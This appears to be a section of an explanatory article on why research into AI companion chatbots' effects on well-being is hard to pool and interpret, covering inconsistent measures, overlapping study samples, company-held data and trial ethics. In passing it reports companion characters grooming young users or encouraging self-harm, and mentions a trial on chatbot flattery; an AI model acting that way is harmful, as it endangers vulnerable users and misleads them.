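Combining many small studies into one estimate, as medical researchers often do, requires the studies to have tested roughly the same thing, and studies of AI companions often haven't. Imagining the Digital Future, for example, counts people who use a chatbot for entertainment as companion users. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found a surprising overlap between ChatGPT and Replika users in personality and mental health, which is some reason to study them together, though similar people can still use the two products differently. What counts as companion use can shift even within one study. Zhang and colleagues first asked people to choose their main reason for using chatbots, and a year later had them rate several reasons separately.

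Studies also measure different outcomes. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and contact with people on two separate scales, while Kirk and colleagues combined the two into one score. Zhang and colleagues combined loneliness with life satisfaction and mood. Converting every result into standard deviations puts them on the same scale, but their average would be hard to interpret if a companion made someone both less lonely and less sociable. Researchers are still working out how to define the harms of chatbots and how to measure them in real-world settings, and the Stanford Center for Digital Health helped convene a workshop on both questions.

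Chatbots also change faster than journals publish. The first Character.AI survey ended in January 2025, and Stanford HAI reported its publication in a journal in August 2026. The researchers couldn't tell whether the app had changed during the study because they had no access to the company's records of software or moderation changes. Researchers also revise their articles, so a reviewer could easily rely on an outdated version of the one by Fang and colleagues.

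### The same researchers, and perhaps the same people

A few laboratories produce much of the evidence. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist at Stanford, is an author of both Character.AI articles, the trial in which people gave up AI, the three-week flattery trial and the Stanford workshop report. These projects use quite different designs, but colleagues tend to share questionnaires, recruitment websites and expectations, so five publications from overlapping teams are weaker confirmation than five from independent teams.

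The two Character.AI articles probably also share most of their participants. Both teams recruited Americans through Prolific who had used the app for over a month and talked to at least three characters. Both paid them $4, and their data collection periods overlap. The first article has 1,131 participants and the second began with 1,182, 51 more. Based on the published percentages, the second sample had about 20 more men, 28 more women and four more non-binary people, which accounts for the difference, allowing for rounding. The numbers of new and long-standing users are also consistent with the second sample being the first with about 50 people added.

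Zhang and colleagues cite the first article as earlier research, so a reader could easily think the two articles are independent. The follow-up a year later is new evidence, but most of the original answers are not.

The two articles also appear to disagree. In the first, people who used chatbots more intensely were happier. In the second, more intense use went with lower well-being a year later, after accounting for initial well-being. If the articles largely studied the same people, a different kind of user can't explain the contrast. Perhaps the effects of heavy use take time to appear, or people who became unhappy during the year turned to chatbots. Happy, heavy users were also among the least likely to return, and their loss may have contributed to the contrast in a way the correction didn't remove.

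### Data that companies hold

Companies have records of what millions of people say to chatbots, but outside researchers usually have to ask users for theirs. In the first Character.AI survey, people who shared chats chose which ones to share and had to install a browser extension to do so. Another team built a list of companions' harmful behaviours from 35,290 excerpts of conversations between 10,149 people and Replika, according to Tech Policy Press. That averages about 3.5 excerpts per person, too few to follow how a relationship develops.

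Researchers describe these gaps themselves in a Stanford report by Linthicum and colleagues, published in September 2026. The report came out of a November 2025 workshop with people from universities, campaign groups and companies including OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI. It describes the overall effect of companions on individuals and society as an open empirical question. Linthicum and colleagues ask universities for long-term evidence and for shared benchmarks, which would help with the problem of studies measuring different outcomes. They also call for closer partnerships, in which companies would supply data from real use and academics would supply independence and rigour.

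Researchers may find it hard to stay independent in such a partnership. Two of the workshop's seven organisers work for Anthropic, and four of the 11 authors of the trial by Fang and colleagues work for OpenAI. Company staff can make possible a study that nobody else could run, as they did with this trial, but a company can also refuse the next study if it dislikes the research question. A 2026 report published by the Virginia Division of Legislative Services instead recommends a law on chatbots that would, among other things, require transparency from companies so that independent researchers can build up evidence.

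Even complete records of users' conversations from every company wouldn't show how those users treat the people around them. To find out, researchers would need to link the records, with everyone's consent, to reports from the people each user lives with.

### Who can ethically take part

The people critics worry about most are the hardest to study. De Freitas singles out adolescents, whose social sensitivity develops before their impulse control, and elderly people who have lost the relatives or pets they cared for. According to Common Sense Media, most American teenagers have tried an AI companion, but both Character.AI studies recruited only adults.

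Doctors generally accept random assignment when experts don't know which treatment is better. The overall effect of companions is unknown, so a trial might meet that standard, but it could still expose users to rare, serious harm. The first Character.AI article cites documented cases in which characters on such platforms groomed young users or encouraged self-harm. Few parents or ethics committees would agree to assign a thirteen-year-old to an app with that record for a year to study whether she learned to apologise.

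Taking companions away has risks too. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. In another, users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than that of any other technology. The only loss they expected to mourn more was that of a pet. Even a two-week ban could be dangerous for people like these.

In one gentler design, researchers could recruit teenagers who already use a chatbot and randomly offer half of their families a free tool for limiting it. Nobody would have to start or stop using the chatbot. The researchers would then compare all the families who got the offer with all those who didn't, whether or not they used the tool. The drawback is that the trial might have to be very large. If only one family in four took up the offer, the average effect would be a quarter of what it would be if every family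 did, and the trial would need about 16 times as many people to detect it.

To study isolated adults, researchers could recruit people who have already asked for an AI companion, and randomly give it to some at once and to others three months later. A third group could get regular visits from a volunteer. Everyone would eventually receive the companion they had asked for, and the researchers could stay in touch with anyone who seemed to be getting worse. But three months is too short to observe a change of character, and a longer wait would be harder to justify.
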